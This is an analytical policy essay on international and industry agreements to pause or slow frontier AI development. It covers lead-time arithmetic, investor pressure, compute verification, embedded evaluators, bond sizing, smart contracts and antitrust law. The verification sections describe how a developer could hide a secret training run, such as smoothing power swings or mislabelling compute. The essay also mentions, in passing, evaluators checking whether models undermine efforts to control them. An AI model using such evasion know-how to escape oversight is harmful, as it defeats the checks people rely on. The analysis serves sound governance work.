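A developer is unlikely to sign an agreement without knowing how it could resume work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how this could happen under a treaty between NATO members and China that would cap the computing power used to train a model. AI would continue to improve under the cap through better data and algorithms. The parties would raise the cap in stages.

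Finke argues that a condition for raising the cap should reflect the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave governments enough freedom and, ideally, have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. Everyone can verify that a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. A panel of experts could assess the risk directly, but governments might disagree with its judgment, and companies with a financial interest would try to influence the panel.

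Finke recommends a fixed initial period. A new organization, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for safe development that apply once the period ends. A fixed end date lets developers who expect the agreement to lapse prepare to speed up as soon as it does. A company could spend a six-month pause planning a very large training run and start it on the first day afterward. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce this rush.

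A government could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty began building one, the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead.

A four-month notice period could be too long for companies that had stopped work completely. If their closest outside rival was four months behind, a member that gave notice on the first day of the pause could not resume until the rival had caught up. The notice period has to be shorter than the lead members expect to have left.

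### Who must be in

Developers that don't join could keep advancing while members held back. The main concerns are developers in China and those that publish their models' weights. Some companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are in both groups.

The case against a partial agreement is serious. If outsiders reach a dangerous capability anyway, the members have only changed who gets there first, and the new leader may be less careful. If that leader publishes its model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Members that had lost their lead would also find it harder to study the most capable systems or to influence how others used them. Letting rivals catch up would also create a close race, which is when the temptation to speed up is strongest. Amodei considers it unacceptable for an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. The Indian Express'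 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Amodei responds to this objection that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei does, especially in terms of China's ability to push the frontier forward itself. A developer that is good at reproducing others' advances may slow down when it has nothing new to reproduce. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead.

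Suppose that members are L months ahead of outsiders, that both have been advancing at the same pace, and that progress can be measured on a single scale. If members slow to a fraction s of that pace while outsiders maintain it, the lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so outsiders catch up after L/(1 − s) months.

| Members' pace | Outsiders 2 months behind | Outsiders 4 months behind | Outsiders 7 months behind |
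|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half their former pace | 4 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters of it | 8 months | 16 months | 28 months |

Slowing down more gently makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay. Members who work at half pace for eight months make four months of progress, so they end up four months behind where they would otherwise have been, just as if they had stopped for four months. In general, the delay that members can accumulate before outsiders catch up equals the size of their lead. The slower, longer version might still be more useful, because safety researchers would have new models to study along the way.

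Amodei hopes for a longer delay. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If the nearest outsiders were only four months behind and did not slow down, the members of a partial agreement could not delay for a year and stay ahead.

Estimates of the actual lag vary. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, based on a 2026 estimate by Emberson. The commenter on the proposed pledge for AI researchers put the lag at two to five months for the developers he trusted least. These figures may not reflect developers' unreleased models. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, so a comparison of public models could understate its lead.

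American holdouts could matter more than Chinese ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a company one month behind stayed out of an agreement, the participants could stop for only a month before it caught up. An agreement therefore needs every developer whose lag is shorter than the intended delay to take part. A six-week delay might require only the leading American companies, while a one-year delay would also require Chinese developers if they are seven months behind.

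These results depend heavily on outsiders keeping their pace. Some of their progress may come from members' published research, stolen models or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If outsiders had fewer advances to copy and fell to three-quarters of the members' former pace, a four-month lead would last 16 months with members at half pace, and would produce eight months of delay. If members also worked at three-quarters of their former pace, the lead would never run out. But if outsiders used AI to work 25% faster, the lead would last just over five months with members at half pace.

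Amodei supports stricter controls on chip exports, theft and distillation. These could slow Chinese developers, but they could also make China less willing to join a slowdown. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Members could protect themselves with a clause that releases them from the slowdown when outsiders come too close. With a seven-month lead, they could work at half pace until the lead shrank to three months. This would take eight months and delay their progress by four. An independent body would have to estimate the lead, and if it overestimated by two months, members would be released with a lead of only one month.

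A partial agreement could therefore realistically gain a few months, but is poorly suited to gaining a year. Once members use their lead to slow down, they also can't use it again. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With Alaga and Schuett's trigger, members would keep their lead until a model failed a test, but by then they might need more than a few months to fix the problem.

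### Whether investors would let developers slow down

Slowing down could also be difficult because developers have promised to spend enormous sums. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Many of the commitments run for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

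Fixed payments could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, mutual slowing is worth 4 to a developer and racing alone is worth 3. If slowing leaves the developer paying 1.5 for computers it cannot use, mutual slowing is worth only 2.5. The developer would then do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would slow.

However, the computers don't have to sit idle. Alaga and Schuett point out that developers can plan in advance to use them for other projects, and developers could also use them to serve customers. An agreement that restricted training but allowed sales would cost developers less than one that restricted releases, and it would slow frontier development more.

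There is some recent evidence that investors will accept short delays. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the share price was up about 10% on the day of the disclosure. Other news may have caused the rise, but the delay did not obviously hurt the share price.

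Reuters also sees signs of investor pressure, because Anthropic chose a 14-day wait when Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may also have chosen the shorter wait because it is waiting alone, whereas Amodei recommended the longer one as a rule for all developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling the company's setbacks in launching models "costly delays".

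Anthropic could shorten or cancel its delay at any time. Investors might object more strongly to an agreement that took this decision away from management, especially one that could last a year. A developer that expected to sign such an agreement could negotiate the right to postpone deliveries and payments for computing power during an agreed pause. Its suppliers would probably charge for this right, and paying for it would give rivals better evidence of the developer's intentions than another public statement would.

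## Detecting and penalising a breach

Suppose developer B signs an agreement to stop large training runs for six months. Its rivals would want to know whether those runs have stopped, whether B has moved the computing power to other work that advances capabilities, and whether B's AI systems are still improving their successors. The table shows how far rivals can answer each question with four kinds of check.

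| Method | Have large runs stopped? | Has computing power moved to other capability work? | Is AI still improving its successors? | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they can see every run | Often | Roughly | Yes, at Anthropic and, with narrower access, at OpenAI |
| Records of chips and their use | Yes, if complete | Only if B labels its work honestly | No | Developers keep their own logs |
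| Power and data center monitoring | Sometimes | No | No | Yes, but imprecise |
| Checks built into hardware | In principle | In part | No | Mostly not |

### Whether large training runs have stopped

A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips for weeks, so checking for a breach can start with counting chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global register of AI chips, records of who holds them as they change hands, and identity checks on customers who buy computing power.

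Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ten thousand chips would complete 10²⁵ operations, a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, in about 29 days, while one thousand would need about 290. If a register accounts for all but 1,000 of B's chips, rivals can rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations during a six-month pause, but they can't if 10,000 are missing. The register would also have to cover chips that B rents, including those abroad. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that any fixed ceiling becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations, so regulators would have to revise it often.

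Power use is visible from further away. Analysts already estimate the capacity of large data centers from satellite images of their cooling equipment, which makes a big undeclared site hard to hide. But B would keep its known sites running to serve customers, so high power use there would not prove a breach. Training can produce a pattern in power use, because thousands of chips pause and resume together. Meta reported in 2024 that this caused swings of tens of megawatts while it trained its Llama 3 models. Operators can smooth out the swings by giving idle chips meaningless calculations, and they have good engineering reasons to do so.

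Checks inside the chips could be more precise. Some AI chips can already issue a signed report of their internal software and settings, which an outsider can verify without trusting the owner. A pause would require more than such reports, and Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips that enforce a cap on operations, and "offline licensing", under which a chip stops working after a set amount of computing unless its owner obtains a new license. They concede that not all of their mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes. In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Baker, Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches, some based on chips or devices attached to them and others on people, such as whistleblower programs. They also found that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

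### Whether the computing power has moved

B could stop training its next large model and use the chips for smaller experiments, producing training data, or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating the model's answers, which looks much like serving customers from the outside, so a power meter is little help. A cap on individual runs could also miss work that B had split into many small runs.

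B's records are more useful, because large developers use software that assigns chips to jobs and logs how long each job lasts. An evaluator can compare the total chip-hours with the uses B has declared. Suppose B has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. B declares 1.6 million for customer traffic, 0.3 million for safety research and 0.2 million for maintenance. The remaining 0.3 million is the output of 12,500 chips running around the clock, enough to complete 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

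It is harder to judge whether the 0.3 million hours labelled "safety research" were spent on safety, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. An evaluator would have to read the code and talk to the researchers, and might still disagree with them.

Even a company's own staff can miss the significance of what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, in the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Unlike those engineers, evaluators looking for a breach might be dealing with a company that wants to mislead them.

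### Whether AI is still improving its successors

The closest existing test of this question is an assessment that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out inside Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

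METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, mostly to assist people. Counting only chips would therefore have missed most of the change. Asking employees was not a reliable substitute. In informal polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

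The wide range also limits what such an assessment could be used to enforce. If Anthropic had promised to cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 times the earlier rate to 1.5, both figures would lie well inside METR's range. With an assessment like this one, which took eleven weeks, evaluators could probably detect a large slowdown or acceleration but not a modest breach.

Developers could make breaches easier to detect by restricting specific practices instead of the overall pace of development. The waiting period that Amodei proposed for new models is one example. Evaluators could check who had access to a model and when, without estimating how much the model sped up the work.

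### Who has been let in, and on what terms

METR's regular access to Anthropic began in October 2026 under a separate arrangement. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

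OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. One of them, METR, will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities within that run. The table gives the terms for the other three and for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that works with Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
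| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people spend four months investigating whether models undermine attempts to control them | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks | Its own report, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analyzes the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings will be public |

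OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators are clearly narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-like access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

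Two of the restrictions would matter a great deal in a pacing agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. An evaluator confined to specific models is unlikely to find an undisclosed one. Apollo's team may also speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would discourage an employee who wanted to report a secret training run. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

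Under its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public so.

These evaluators all assess whether models are safe or how well a company manages risk. None has announced a mandate to check whether a developer has slowed down.

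### Whether the evaluators are independent

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

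Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, fits this standard awkwardly because Anthropic pays it for the work and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace, and METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of AI research, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

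There is also some evidence that METR will disagree with a company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This could give rivals some reassurance, because an evaluator that found a breach would also have to contradict the company that gave it access.

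An evaluator still has a reason to soften its criticism if it needs the developer's permission to stay. The members of a pacing agreement could reduce this pressure by appointing evaluators jointly, paying them from a common fund and treating the removal of an evaluator as a breach.

There may also be too few embedded evaluators. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process behind them. He argues that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A small team is probably less of a problem for detecting a secret run than for judging overall safety, since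 a few people can reconcile chip records if they get complete ones.

### Checking compliance without revealing trade secrets

A developer needs to know whether its rival kept a promise, but the rival will not want to reveal how it trains its models. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic illustrates the conflict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), partly on the grounds that the details could have shown other developers how to go faster. Publishing such details under a pacing agreement would work against the agreement's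 purpose.

The simplest solution is to let an evaluator see the evidence and report only a conclusion in a form the members have agreed on. For each month, the evaluator could state that B complied, that B did not comply, or that it could not tell. Without the last option, an evaluator whom B had kept out of a building would have to either accuse B of a breach or report that B had complied.

Cryptography can reduce how much the evaluator has to see. At the end of each day, B could compute a hash of its training logs and send it to its rivals. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs but doesn't reveal their contents. Months later, the evaluator would pick segments of the logs at random, and B would show it only those segments, in a secure room. The evaluator would check that they match the hashes, then rerun the recorded calculations to see whether they produce the recorded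 results. Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar scheme in 2023.

If B has falsified 5% of the segments and the inspector checks 20, the chance of finding at least one falsified segment is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Checking 60 raises it to about 95%. This works only for chips whose logs B has handed over, so the inspector would still need the chip count to know that no logs were missing.

METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI raises a related risk that an evaluator could carry one company's methods to the other, even by accident. Separate teams and a waiting period before an evaluator could take a job with a rival would help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for "cool off periods".

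### How large a bond must be

A check deters cheating only if a developer caught cheating is penalised. The most direct way to arrange this is a bond, an asset that each developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement.

Let G be what a developer gains by cheating, q the chance of detection and B the size of the bond. Assume for now that a cheater keeps its gain even after detection. On average, cheating yields G − qB and complying yields zero, so complying is better when qB is greater than G, or

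B > G / q.

The bond must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection.

Suppose a secret lead is worth $5 billion and the chance of detection is one in two. The bond must then exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable. With a bond of $8 billion, a cheater would gain $5 billion and lose $4 billion on average, for an expected profit of $1 billion. With a bond of $12 billion, it would expect to lose $1 billion.

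Better verification can reduce the size of the bond needed. If the inspector in the previous example checks 20 segments of the logs, the bond must exceed about $7.8 billion. Checking 60 segments lowers this to about $5.2 billion. As long as the cheater keeps its gain, the bond cannot fall below $5 billion, however many segments the inspector checks.

### Late detection and false alarms

If evaluators catch the breach before the developer has benefited, the developer forgoes the gain and loses the bond. Its average return from cheating is then (1 − q)G − qB. With the same numbers, the bond need only exceed $5 billion, half as much as before.

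Delayed detection increases the bond needed to deter a breach. A lead may grow while it stays secret. If it is worth $8 billion by the time evaluators find it, and the cheater keeps it, the bond must exceed $16 billion. Detection may also come after the agreement has ended and the developer has its money back. If half of all breaches are eventually detected, but half of those are detected too late, the chance of detecting a breach in time is one in four and the bond must exceed $20 billion. The escrow agent should therefore hold the bond for some time after the slowdown ends, perhaps a year.

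Honest developers face a different risk. Let f be the chance that an evaluator wrongly finds a breach by a developer that complied. Complying now costs fB on average, so the condition becomes

B > G / (q − f).

With a 10% chance of a false alarm, the bond must exceed $5 billion / 0.4, or $12.5 billion, and each honest developer loses an average of $1.25 billion to false alarms. If an honest developer were as likely to be penalised as one that broke the commitment, no bond would deter a breach.

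A stricter standard of proof helps honest developers but lets more cheaters escape. Suppose it lowers the chance of detection from 50% to 40% and the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 2%. The bond rises slightly, to about $13.2 billion, but most developers would surely prefer the stricter standard because an honest developer's expected loss falls to about $260 million.

A bond costs a developer money even without false alarms. If tying up $10 billion costs the developer 3% a year more than the money earns in escrow, the bond's net cost is $300 million a year. The developer could instead pay a bank or insurer to guarantee the sum. The guarantor would then have its own reason to inspect the developer, or at least to charge a higher fee if it distrusted the developer.

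The largest uncertainty is the value of G. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise other countries not to misuse very powerful AI. It describes a "power shift problem" in which sums that look very large today may seem trivial later if AI brings enormous economic growth. A state with bad intentions could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, then break the promise and accept the penalty. A developer that expected a secret lead to give it control of a much larger industry might likewise accept the loss of a $10 billion bond.

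Their second concern is that a government's intentions can change along with its personnel. Companies change chief executives too, but a bond stays in place when they do.

Taking the bond in the developer's own shares would partly address the power shift problem. If B lodges shares worth $10 billion and a successful breach would raise their value by half, B would stand to lose $15 billion. However, the shares would be worth least if the company was failing, which is when its managers might be most tempted to gamble.

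The members would also have to decide who receives a forfeited bond. If it went to the rivals or the evaluator, they would have a reason to make false accusations. A charity or public research fund unconnected to any of them would be safer.

### Deposits in theory and in the laboratory

Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt worked out in 2009 how deposits could support a public good when no authority can punish free riders afterward. Everyone first decides whether to pay a deposit. If anybody refuses, the organizer refunds all the deposits and people choose whether to contribute with no deposit at stake. If everyone pays, people get their deposits back only if they contribute.

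The five-person game used earlier to test conditional offers shows how this works. Each player in that game loses 4 points by investing, but everyone ends up with 30 if all invest and 10 if nobody does. Suppose the deposit is 5. Once all five have paid it, someone who refuses to invest saves 4 and loses 5, so everyone invests. When deciding whether to pay the deposit, someone who expects the other four to pay does better by paying, which leads to 30 points, than by refusing, which leads to 10.

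A deposit of 3 would fail, because people would rather lose it than invest. If the organizer could detect only half of those who failed to invest, the deposit would have to exceed 8, by the same formula. The design can also fail because people expect each other to refuse to sign, as can any assurance contract that needs every signature.

The 2009 work is a theoretical proof. Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested the idea in the laboratory in 2013, with environmental agreements in mind. Their subjects could pay refundable deposits before deciding how much to contribute to a group project. The deposits increased cooperation when they were large enough to outweigh the gain from free-riding, as the theory predicts.

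This result is encouraging for developers who doubt that anyone would willingly put up money to bind themselves. But the experimenters could see every contribution, so the result supports using deposits once members can observe what others do, but does not show how to make that observation possible.

### Other penalties

A bond is only one way to make a breach expensive.

| Penalty | How quickly it takes effect | Main weakness |
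|---|---|---|
| Forfeited bond | Within days of a finding | Ties up a great deal of money |
| Damages for breach of contract | Often after years | Rivals must prove their losses |
| Arbitration award | After months or years | Still has to be collected |
| Loss of chips or cloud services | At once for rented computers, slowly for owned ones | Suppliers lose revenue |
| Rivals resume the race | At once | Ends the slowdown for everyone |

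To win damages, a rival would have to show how much it lost because B trained a model in secret, and that loss might be almost impossible to estimate. The contract could state a sum in advance, but US courts generally refuse to enforce such a sum if it punishes a breach instead of reasonably estimating the loss. This is a problem for bonds as well, since the formula deliberately sets them above the gain from cheating. Developers could choose English law, which is more flexible. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance.

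Arbitration is more private than a lawsuit and lets the parties choose people who understand AI, but the cases under the Bangladesh Accord took about two years. For AI developers, it would work best with a bond, because the arbitrators would then only have to decide who gets money that an escrow agent already holds.

Cutting off computing power would affect a developer more directly than a fine would. A cloud company could suspend a customer immediately. Suspension would have less effect on a developer that owns its chips, such as Google, which designs chips and runs its own cloud. Offline licensing would affect these developers too, because they would need new licenses to keep using the chips they already had. Suppliers would need a strong reason to take part, since they would be turning away some of their largest customers.

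If evaluators find a breach, the other developers retaliate by resuming the race, which needs no court, escrow agent or supplier. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows roughly when this threat is enough to deter cheating. If its payoffs are monthly, each developer earns 3 when both slow down, 1 when both race, and 4 when it races alone. Over a twelve-month agreement, complying earns 36. Cheating for d months before detection, followed by a race, earns 4d + (12 − d), or 12 + 3d. This is more than 36 only if d is greater than eight, so the threat works as long as rivals detect the breach within eight months.

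Rivals have less time to detect a breach if the cheater keeps some of its lead. If it earns 2 a month after detection instead of 1, its total is 24 + 2d, and rivals have to detect the breach within six months. Retaliation is a poor response to doubtful evidence, because one false alarm could end an agreement that everyone was keeping. Members could begin with a milder response, such as allowing the others to do as much extra training as the cheater did.

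Outside evaluators cannot impose any of these penalties on their own, so the agreement would have to state which findings lead to which penalties.

### What smart contracts can do

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and moves digital assets when set conditions are met. It suits the Gerber and Wichardt design. Each developer would send its deposit to the program by a deadline. If any deposit was missing, the program would refund the others. If all arrived, it would hold them until the agreement ended. No developer would have to trust a rival, or an escrow agent whom a rival might influence, to release the money.

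The program cannot observe whether B trained a model in secret. It must rely on a report from outside the blockchain (programmers call this an oracle), and it will pay out even if the report is false. The members could require signatures from three of five evaluators. If each evaluator had a 50% chance of detecting a breach and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors were independent, this rule would leave the chance of detection at 50% but cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.9%. The bond in the earlier example would then fall from $12.5 billion to about $10.2 billion. In practice the evaluators' errors would not be independent, because B could show all five the same misleading records.

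Automatic payment also makes mistakes harder to correct. A 30-day delay between a finding and the payment would allow time for an appeal, but somebody would have to decide it, so the program would depend on human judgment again. Using a dollar-linked digital currency would also require trusting the company that issues it, because the issuers of the main ones can freeze them.

For a few large American companies, an escrow account at a bank would probably work as well as a smart contract, with fewer technical risks. A smart contract would be more useful between developers in the United States and China, if neither side trusted the other's banks and courts with the money.

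## Whether competition law allows it

Developers that signed a pacing agreement backed by inspections and bonds would be promising their competitors that they will hold back their own products. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop companies from making such promises. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause, and the arrangements that rivals could rely on most are generally the hardest to defend.

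### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any contract. For example, a shop that agrees to buy all its bread from one baker is no longer free to buy it elsewhere. The Supreme Court therefore applies Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints, which courts identify in two ways.

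An agreement is illegal per se if it belongs to a category that courts condemn without examining the agreement's effects or the parties' motives. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If three bakers agree to bake fewer loaves so that they can charge more, they have broken the law by agreeing, even if they spend the extra money on cleaner ovens.

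Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, usually in a market where the companies have real power. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by letting them make a product that none of them could make alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants win most of these cases, so the court's choice of test strongly affects the outcome.

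The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce the Act. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*), and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. A developer could therefore still be sued even if it persuaded the federal government not to act against it.

### The argument that a coordinated pause is illegal

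The argument has five steps:

1. Frontier developers compete with one another.
2. They make an agreement when they accept a coordinated pause.
3. The agreement restricts output, because they develop and release less than they otherwise would.
4. Courts condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output, normally per se.
5. Safety is no defense, because competitors may not argue that competition itself is too dangerous.

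The developers clearly compete. In August 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition among large language model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

Whether developers have made an agreement depends on how they commit themselves. A company that decides on its own to slow down has not made an agreement, even if it hopes others will follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough by itself to support a claim of conspiracy. But companies can make an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors. Each knew the others had received them, and the Court treated their compliance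 as a conspiracy.

Conditional promises are especially risky under competition law. "We will slow down if you do" is an offer, and a rival that slows down in response may have accepted it. Even the offer alone can lead to enforcement action. In 2006 the FTC reached a settlement with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public earnings call to describe the terms on which his company would end a price war. The FTC did not need to show that Valassis' rival had agreed.

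The claim that a pause restricts output is less settled. A developer that paused training could sell as many subscriptions as before, and could use the freed computers to serve more customers. But customers can lose when competitors agree to stop improving their products. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back from developing equipment that reduces smog, and the companies settled. Holland & Knight therefore warn that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of AI development as an output restriction. An agreement to delay releases would fit that description more easily than an agreement to delay training.

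Courts also don't condemn every output restriction per se. They hesitate when they have little experience with the type of arrangement, or when an industry needs some cooperation to have a product at all. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit that American universities had placed on televised football games, because sports teams have to agree on some rules before they can play each other. The universities still lost, so AI developers could also lose under the rule of reason.

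Developers already sell frontier AI without a joint pause, so they could not easily claim that it needs one to exist. They would have a stronger argument if the pause were a minor part of a larger collaboration. Suppose three developers discover the same security flaw in their models and agree to hold back new releases for six weeks while they work together on a repair. A court might call the delay "ancillary" to the repair work and apply the rule of reason. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second agreement is much safer legally but does not include a pause.

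### Whether safety can be a defense

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is beneficial, and judges could not reopen the question for one industry. It added that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

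The developers' case for a pause is similar, because they argue that competition makes them neglect safety. Felstead sees some room for a different result, because the potential harm from AI is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not party to any sale. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. The harm to outsiders is a fairly weak distinction, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A better reason for leniency is that the restriction is narrow. A pause could last six weeks and apply to one type of model, whereas the engineers' ban applied to every project indefinitely.

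Developers could also argue that a pause would strengthen competition. If businesses would buy more AI services once they trusted the models, a short delay might increase sales over several years. Developers could make this argument without claiming that competition is dangerous, but they would need evidence for it. A plaintiff could reply that any developer can earn customers' trust by testing its own models thoroughly.

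No such argument would help if a court applied the per se rule. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though better pay might well have improved the defense their clients received.

The competition-law argument against a coordinated pause is strong when competitors only promise each other to stop, and weaker when they agree to a short delay as part of joint safety work. But a developer's lawyers may advise against even an agreement they could probably defend. Felstead points to the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, further class actions, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal agencies decide.

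### Why credible terms increase the legal risk

Felstead ranks the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing by legal risk.

| Version | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Low | Each developer decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Intermediate | Each developer contracts only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test stops another's work |
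| Pausing agreement | High | Competitors promise each other to restrict development and supply |
| Required by law | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

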